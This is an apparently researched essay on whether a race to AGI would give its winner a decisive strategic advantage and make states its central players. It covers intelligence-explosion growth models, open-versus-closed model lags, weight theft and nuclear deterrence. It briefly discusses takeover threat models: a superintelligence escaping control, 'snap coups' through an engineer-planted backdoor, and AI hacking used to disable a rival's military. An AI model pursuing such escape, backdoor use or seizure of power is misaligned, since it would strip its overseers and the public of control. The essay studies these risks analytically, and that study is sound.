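# Is the race to AGI decisive, and would that make states its central players?

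## The argument and its terms

Many of the people who build, fund and govern artificial intelligence describe its development as a race, and some expect the race to have a single winner. They believe that whoever first builds AI able to match or surpass humans across the board will gain a superiority that nobody else can overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes several versions of this view, including Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who hold it often add that governments will or should take over the work, because so large a prize cannot stay with private companies. The full argument has more steps, and its critics do not all reject the same ones.

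### AGI, superintelligence and the companies building them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above fieldmice. There is no agreed test for either. A few researchers say AGI already exists, while the 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade.

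Most of the organisations trying to build such systems are companies. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The labs employ the researchers and decide what to train next. They also hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy and run. So anyone who argues that states would be central to the race has to explain how that would come about when companies now control most of the work.

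An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. People still direct most of that research. If AI systems took it over, each generation would help build a better successor that did the same work faster, and the loop could spread from software to chip design and manufacturing. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

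The powers that people expect the winner of a race to AGI to have, such as new weapons and the ability to disarm a rival, are mostly those of superintelligence. A lab whose AI equals a good engineer has a very valuable product, but to dominate anyone it must also reach superintelligence first, and by a sufficient margin.

"Margin" can mean either a lead or a capability gap. A lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. A six-month lead means a small capability gap when systems improve slowly, but during an intelligence explosion it could separate an AI that works like a competent researcher from one that no human can match.

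### The six steps

In full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Being first yields a large lead. The first developer to reach AGI pulls away from the others, most plausibly because its systems speed up its own research.
2. The lead converts into power over rivals, through weapons, wealth or both.
3. The winner controls its systems, which do what their operators want.
4. So the race is decisive.
5. Governments recognise this, and they can act on it in time.
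6. So states are the central players.

A central player is an actor whose decisions determine who builds the most capable AI, how its holders secure it and what they use it for. Taxing AI companies, buying their products or fining them for breaking privacy law gives a government a role in the race but does not make it central.

The claim that the race is decisive depends on all three premises above. A long lead has little strategic value if extra capability does not turn into weapons, wealth or leverage, and a developer that loses control of its systems has not won. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up at the top of the international order, where the winning state had hoped to be.

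Experts divide along these same lines. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts published expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. Believers in dominance expect one actor to gain a lead in AI, the lead to bring power over the others, and the systems to stay under control. Believers in extinction largely agree about the pace of progress and the power of the resulting systems, but they expect humanity to lose control of them. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the rest, so they deny that a lead in AI would let one state dominate the others. The paper draws on statements rather than a poll, so it cannot be used to estimate how many experts are in each camp, and it notes that many hedge between the doctrines. Two of its four authors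 work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The sorting is still useful because it shows that the dominance and extinction camps disagree about a single premise, control. Both think that humans could not rein in an uncontrolled superintelligence, but they disagree about whether engineers will solve the control problem in time.

The step from a decisive race to states being its central players has received less scrutiny. A faster intelligence explosion makes a huge lead more plausible but leaves governments less time to notice and step in. If a lab went from AGI to superintelligence in a few weeks, the race could be decisive and yet end before officials had agreed on what was happening. The argument therefore requires an explosion fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for governments to respond.

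"The winner" could also be a company, and a company with power over every foreign rival would presumably have power over its own government too. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer planted, overthrows the political authority that was supposed to be in charge. A decisive race would therefore give states a strong motive to take control of AI development, but they might not succeed.

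### From Good to the "Manhattan Project-like program"

The parts of the argument date from different times, and the role of the state was added last. The British statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He added the earliest form of the control premise, which was that the machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His opening sentence, though, is about the benefit to mankind and does not mention one nation building the machine before another.

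pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, follows the idea from Good through the novelist Vernor Vinge to two writers who made it a matter of competition. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who coined the term "pivotal act" for using an AI that shares its makers' goals to halt every competing project. The other was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom asked whether the front-runner in AI would gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage. He treated the size of the winning project as an open question, with international collaboration among the possibilities.

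Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, tied all this to the rivalry between the United States and China. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he claimed that superintelligence would give its holder "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world had to get there first. The essays circulated widely among technologists and officials, and Ivanka Trump publicly recommended them. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the race argument's current prominence to that year and mainly to two texts, Aschenbrenner's essays and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

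The argument reached an official document within months. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), released on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but they were voting on the whole document, not on this recommendation individually.

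The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". By the usual definitions that is close to superintelligence, so they were asking Congress to race for something well beyond a machine that does skilled office work. Their proposal invoked the Manhattan Project, in which the Army directed the building of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, but the means they proposed were milder. They asked for multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue for defence supplies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed the emphasis on contracts, telling Axios (2025) that "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

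As Mateusz reports, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence in their recommendation that China's government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the United States. Mateusz adds that an American crash programme might create the race it was meant to answer. USCC still covers AI, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control the "AI stack", from chip wafers to model weights.

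### How much "decisive" has to mean

Bostrom defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage when its superiority, in technology and in other respects, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this ability and choose not to use it. The power to destroy enemies is not enough, since a country with a large nuclear arsenal can do that without being able to govern them. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. It also says that the standard changes over time, since a technology that was sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to conquer anyone today. An actor that used its advantage could form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making.

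This test is hard to meet against a rival with nuclear weapons, which usually has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage would have to defeat that capacity by destroying the weapons, removing the leaders who would order their use, or making the retaliation tolerable. Otherwise fear of retaliation would deter the winner just as it deters nuclear powers now.

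pimpale also proposes a different definition, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. This is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's in one respect, because the winner need only freeze its rivals' progress and not rule them. In another respect it is harder, because a weapon that its owner would never use no longer counts. A plague that killed 99% of humanity might be decisive in the hands of terrorists and worthless to a democracy.

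The American monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, shows how much the answer depends on which test of decisiveness is used. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs of its own, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. By pimpale's test the advantage was therefore not decisive. By Bostrom's it is debatable, and readers of his book disagreed about it in the comments under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter. One commenter, JoshuaFox, thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept producing bombs. Another, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have led it to advance across the rest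 of Europe. Lumifer's reply is persuasive for the first year or so, when the United States had few bombs. In any case, the United States certainly had a large but temporary superiority.

Talk of "winning the AI race" slides between claims of very different strength, and each supports different conclusions.

| Claim | What the winner has | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Some benefit from being first, lasting or not | Companies have reason to hurry, and governments may have reason to subsidise them |
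| Winning matters greatly | Much more wealth, bargaining power or military strength, but not the means to dictate terms | Governments have reason to fund, guard and supervise the labs |
| Temporary superiority | Overwhelming power for a limited period | The leader has a reason to act before the period ends, and rivals have a reason to act before it begins |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Power sufficient for complete world domination | Second place may be irrecoverable, so very large risks can look worth taking to avoid it |

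The case for a government takeover of AGI development does not depend on the strongest claim, that the winner would dominate the world permanently. The American government ran the Manhattan Project, which gave it a four-year nuclear monopoly but not world domination. The case for guarding model weights against foreign spies likewise requires only that winning matters greatly. The case for racing at the expense of safety depends more on what losing would mean. A government might accept a considerable chance of losing control of its own AI to avoid permanent subjection, but the same gamble would be reckless if coming second meant only some years in a weaker bargaining position.

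In Mateusz's account, such a lesser victory might make the United States strong enough to win a war against China and its partners, though with sizable losses, or it might strengthen the US negotiating position but still require compromise. Neither outcome would let the United States impose its values without unacceptable losses, and most advocates of racing have not explained what they would do with such an advantage.

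Threats against the leader also depend on how decisive the race is. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. A state would hardly risk a war over some lost market share, but it might well do so if it expected to lose its independence, or its nuclear deterrent for even a few years.

Writers on the race do not always distinguish between the grades of advantage. Situational Awareness illustrates a decisive military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground campaign of 100 hours. That was decisive on the battlefield, but Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years. An earlier version of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey by Amadori and colleagues, quotes Amodei as writing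 that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Mateusz treats such phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That is too hasty in Amodei's case, because he says only that the superiority might become a durable advantage. Kuiken made a still weaker claim when he gave his reason for the commission's proposal, telling Axios that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

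Critics tend to target the strongest version of the claim that the race is decisive. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead large enough for a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than racers suppose, partly because a competitor can steal the leader's weights and catch up. If they are right, the case for accepting almost any risk to win the race loses its basis, but a state could still care a great deal about which country is ahead.

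### Prediction, recommendation or modelling assumption

"States are the central players" can be a forecast, a piece of advice or a convention that an analyst adopts as a starting point. Aschenbrenner offers both a forecast and advice. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he forecasts a government project, meaning AGI development that a state directs through ownership, contracts or a joint venture with companies. "My main claim is not normative, but descriptive", he writes, and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to outright nationalisation. Others speak of soft nationalisation, in which a state's control over the labs grows through law, contracts and security rules while the labs' ownership stays the same.

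He then argues that it would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. In his view, startups cannot protect their weights from Chinese intelligence, no chief executive should have sole command of what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and commercial rivals will not slow down together when safety requires it. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, but still holds that "of the options we have, The Project is the only sane one".

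Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on his advice more than his disclaimer implies. He expects officials to act because he expects them to find the reasons for his advice convincing once the danger is plain. If those reasons are poor, or if officials never come to see them, the forecast loses much of its support. It could still come true, because governments act on what they believe, and a widespread but mistaken belief that the race is decisive could bring the state in as surely as a correct one. Showing that superintelligence confers no lasting advantage would therefore not show that governments will stay out.

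Advice needs different support. The advantage must be real, or at least likely enough to plan around, and the project must be compared with other options, such as regulated companies or an international agreement. Mateusz distinguishes two further claims that advocates of an American project usually leave unstated: that it would be good for the United States to hold a decisive advantage, and that racing for one remains its best option after China and others have reacted. The six steps above establish neither claim, so a reader in Delhi or Brussels could accept all six and still conclude that nobody should run such a project.

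The sentence is a common modelling assumption in the theory of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model of the strategic dynamics between geopolitical superpowers and concludes that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine the case for racing on the two assumptions they find behind it: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors who know this. Such simplifications are legitimate and necessary for building a model, but they are not evidence that states are in charge, because the analyst assumed this from the start.

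Not everyone assumes that states would be the central players. Rendall and colleagues write that some authors expect superintelligence to let "a state or non-state actor" take over the world. pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work as open threats, which usually only nation-states can hold, from capabilities that work only in secret, such as a hidden drone swarm held by an AI lab. A model with two governments as its players leaves out that lab and assumes that each government can make its own companies stop.

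## How a head start could become a large lead

The leading developers are only months apart, so the first to reach AGI would pull away only if something turned those months into a much larger difference in capability. An intelligence explosion could do this, and simple arithmetic shows how large the difference could become and how long it would last.

### What a lead of four months is worth

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, four months later. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio between their capabilities depends only on how many times capability doubles in those four months. If it doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, it doubles four times during the same lead, so the leader is always 16 times as capable.

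Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate. In an intelligence explosion the rate would rise. A common way to represent this is the equation

dx/dt = x^(1+k)

in which x is capability, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve heads for infinity at a definite date, T. The solution is x = (k(T − t))^(−1/k). A follower who trails by L months is on the same curve but with a blow-up date of T + L, so the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

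((T + L − t) / (T − t))^(1/k)

For k = 1 this simplifies to 1 + L/(T − t), which means that the leader is twice as capable when the time remaining equals the lead. With a lead of four months, the ratios are:

| Time before the leader's blow-up date | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1 month | 25 | 5 | 2.24 |
| A quarter of a month | 289 | 17 | 4.12 |

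A small gap in capability today is weak evidence that the gap will stay small. In the middle column, the leader is only a third more capable than the follower a year before the blow-up date, which would look like a close race. Eleven months later the leader is five times as capable, although its lead is still four months.

In these models, the follower reaches every milestone exactly four months after the leader, so the lead in time stays the same even as the gap in capability grows. To lengthen the lead, the leader needs an input that the follower lacks, such as extra chips bought with the revenue from better AI. The follower can shorten the lead by copying the leader.

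The meaning of the ratio also depends on what is being measured. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential on the scale of playing strength from which Elo is derived. Recent models of an intelligence explosion often avoid this problem by tracking computational efficiency instead of intelligence. On that scale, a 16-fold gap means that the leader can run 16 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, not that each of them is 16 times as clever.

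### Why the curve would flatten

Hyperbolic growth cannot continue up to the date when it would become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks it would. He points to the generation time, which is how long each round of AI improving its successor takes. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of training takes months to design, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

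Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only under two conditions. Capability must grow without bound across generations, and the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they take two months in total. If they instead take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, the total time is infinite, so capability can't reach infinity by a finite date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because the very short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

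This matters less for the race than it might seem, because a follower can fall far behind even if capability never becomes infinite. Ord mentions a case in which capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would remain finite at every date. Even so, a leader that started four months before its follower would be about twice as capable after its own first four months, 11 times as capable after eight and 55 times after a year.

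He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through phases, and a four-month lead would mean something different in each. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again but faster, and a doubling time of one month would make the leader 16 times as capable. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling set by the hardware, the algorithms or the training data, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls back towards one as the follower reaches the same ceiling.

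A shortage of computing power could slow the process well before that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A lab with ten times as many AI researchers, but no more chips to test their ideas on, would not get ten times the progress. How far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips is unknown. The paper discusses only one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive. Some improvements in algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so software progress could stall if computing power stopped growing.

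AI may also accelerate only some parts of the work. If code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, even a brilliant AI programmer can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then is held back by the parts of the work AI cannot yet do.

### The lead against the time needed to use it

The follower reaches the ceiling after a delay equal to the leader's head start, so the leader has roughly that long to turn its advantage in capability into power over its rivals. If this takes a year and the lead is four months, the follower will have much the same systems before the leader has finished.

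The deadline is approximate. The gap stays open during the phase of fast exponential growth, which gives the leader longer, and the leader gains more time if it manages to slow its rivals down. But it will also have to use part of its lead for testing and safety. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. If a developer with a four-month lead did so, it would fall two months behind.

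Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, rejects the idea of a decisive advantage on similar grounds. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he writes that China is behind the United States in AI "but not by years", and that its labs would probably follow closely if an American lab built superintelligence. He sees no reason to expect an American monopoly to last longer than the one on the atomic bomb did, unless the advantage is decisive immediately. His conclusion follows if the lag stays at a few months and turning the lead into a decisive advantage takes years, but not if the leader could disable its rivals within weeks.

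How quickly a head start could become a large lead depends on the capabilities involved. A superhuman AI hacker could in principle start attacking computer networks at once, because that needs no factories. AI could also design missile interceptors and drones, but long before anyone could build them in quantity. The claim that a head start of a few months is enough therefore has to rest mostly on capabilities that work with existing hardware.

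### The case for a runaway lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the speed of the intelligence explosion with the usual gap between competitors. He reasoned that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had begun. If the transition took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. He thought either was possible if it took some months. With developers four to seven months apart, the leader would finish a transition of a few weeks before any rival started, but a five-year transition would still be under way for the leader when all the others began theirs.

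Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is more than ten times the usual pace. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years does equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He also claims that in a rapid explosion even "a lead of mere months could be decisive". At that same pace, however, a four-month lead equals only a little over three years of ordinary progress. For it to equal 20 to 30 years, progress would have to run 60 to 90 times as fast as usual.

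So the claim about months needs another justification, and Aschenbrenner gives one. He argues that within those months the leader might go from roughly human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI, and that the first superintelligences might be enough to shut down a rival's military by hacking, before anyone had put them to wider use. He is claiming that there is a threshold beyond which a rival's defences fail altogether. This could be true, but the growth models do not show that such a threshold exists or where it would be.

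A runaway lead may not require an explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, argued in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a gradual transition could still let one side dominate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of ordinary progress every year. That would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a company two years ahead would have a lead equal to 20 years of ordinary progress. This makes Kokotajlo's position more robust than the claim about a lead of months, though it depends on a lead of years, which nobody has now.

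### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Both kinds of runaway lead require AI to make AI research much faster. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues consider perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against it. A familiar reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI research is similar, each new generation of AI researchers has to be considerably better than the last just to maintain the pace.

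Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be to overcome this. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in human staff or computing power when the product of three quantities exceeds one. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so the return is about 1.
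2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.
3. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when the AI systems doing it gain one ECI point.

There is almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed one. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7.

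Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain. They conclude that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

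Some of the uncertainty favours the sceptics. The true figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and an engineer's productivity is only one ingredient of research. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it improves tenfold. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also have grown much faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

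Other evidence also suggests that the loop is strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. Forecasters were cautious in August 2025. A group of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and a group of superforecasters gave a median 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and Clark's could come true without any lasting acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

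Ord shows that even a sound measurement of returns over any limited range cannot establish whether growth will eventually explode, because strong feedback later can make up for weak feedback now. AI might also improve rapidly in software and mathematics, because machines can check the answers, while progress elsewhere remains slow. The leader would then gain a large advantage in hacking before it had one in designing and producing weapons.

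### How far behind the followers are

Measurements of the current lead mostly compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to a May 2026 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

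The same gap can give a different impression in months than in points. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi was therefore five months behind but also nearly 8 points behind, about as much as OpenAI had gained in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The exact gap is uncertain because the confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same pattern with a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

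A gap of eight ECI points corresponds to a little over three times the effective compute, on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. An estimate based on growth rates is similar. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute doubles in a little over three months, so a four-month lead gives the leader about 2.4 times as much. Today's race is therefore close to the mildest example above, in which the leader is always about twice as capable.

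Longer lags appear in more specialised tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on hacking. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tried to break into simulated networks. The main network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and got about as far into the network as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

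The evidence from the networks is weaker because AISI had only a few, and none had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. More importantly, the open models matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. It was still unclear whether followers could repeat those jumps as quickly.

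Later results do not show the lag shrinking further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026 for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It also lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British institute and its American counterpart also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

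These figures also roughly measure the gap between the United States and China, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Chinese companies have closed models too, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower in Epoch's data than the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day. On this evidence, Chinese developers are about four to seven months behind, with the longer lags on harder or less familiar tasks. The evidence covers only released models, and the gap between the systems developers use internally could be larger or smaller.

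### Copying and theft

Followers have caught up before. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on a test of machine-learning programming and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But when OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a capable open one within four months, although it did not fully catch up.

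A follower saves time because it knows what works. It can read published research, hire people from the leader, and train its own model on outputs from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Distillation may have limits, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. Catching up can also be cheap. AISI found that, at list prices, an attempt on its main simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled and $46 with GLM-5.2 itself.

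A leader can make copying harder by keeping its best systems to itself. Distillation requires access to the model, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might rather use its AI for research than sell it. Outsiders would then also lose the information they now use to measure its lead. The record of quick imitation comes from a period when leaders sold access to their best models within months of training them, so it may not apply to the period that matters most.

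A rival could still steal the leader's technology. Aschenbrenner expected the algorithmic advantage of Western labs to matter as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but in 2024 he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms. If spies instead stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

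Whether theft would erase a lead depends on how fast capability is growing, how long the theft takes and how many chips the thief has. Suppose that capability doubles every month and that a thief needs a month to steal the latest weights and get them running. The theft would reduce a 16-fold gap to a twofold one, but the gap would widen again unless the thief could improve the system as fast as the leader does, which takes computing power. In the models that Ord discusses, AI research labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would get only a tenth of the labour from the same weights. It would fall behind and have to keep stealing, while a rival with as many chips as the leader would need to steal the weights only once.

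## Military superiority and nuclear deterrence

The most direct way to turn a lead in AI into power over rivals is with weapons. The two countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear arsenals. Whichever country led would therefore have to defeat an opponent that could destroy its cities in response, which none of the usual historical examples of technological superiority involved.

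### Three precedents

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example of a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, he writes, and its troops were dug in and roughly equal in number to the coalition's. Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers, while the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 soldiers. These are broadly the standard figures, though estimates of the Iraqi dead vary widely and about half of the coalition deaths occurred outside combat.

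The war is good evidence that better sensors and guided weapons can cancel out an enemy's numbers. But the 100-hour ground campaign followed five months of moving troops to the region and more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition fought with weapons that its members had spent years building and training with. A lead in designs alone would not have been enough. Coalition governments were also willing to fight partly because Iraq could not hit back at Washington or London. Even with this superiority, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill. If the Scuds had carried nuclear warheads, that failure would have mattered more than the 3,000 tanks.

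The technological gap was much wider in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that a country which alone had superintelligence could overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The conquest was less one-sided than that implies. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, who had steel, horses and guns, and the following year the Aztecs drove them out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. The city fell in 1521, after smallpox had killed much of its population, to an army in which the Spaniards' local allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Even with a technological lead of centuries, the Spaniards needed two years, local allies and an epidemic to win. They were willing to use their advantage, since they meant to rule and the Aztecs could not harm Spain.

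The closest match to winning a race for a new weapon is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not bring domination. The United States had only about ten bombs at the end of 1946 and roughly 200 three years later. It was also unwilling to use them for conquest, although preventive war had supporters even outside the armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Nor did the monopoly stop the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, from starting a blockade of West Berlin in June 1948 that lasted almost a year.

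By the time the United States had a large nuclear arsenal, it had lost its monopoly. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how weather aircraft collected traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened. A rival's superintelligence would leave no radioactive dust, so a leader in AI might know even less about how long its lead would last. But a leader whose factories could produce new weapons by the thousand would not face the weapons shortage that the United States faced in 1946.

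### Why the weaker side is hard to conquer

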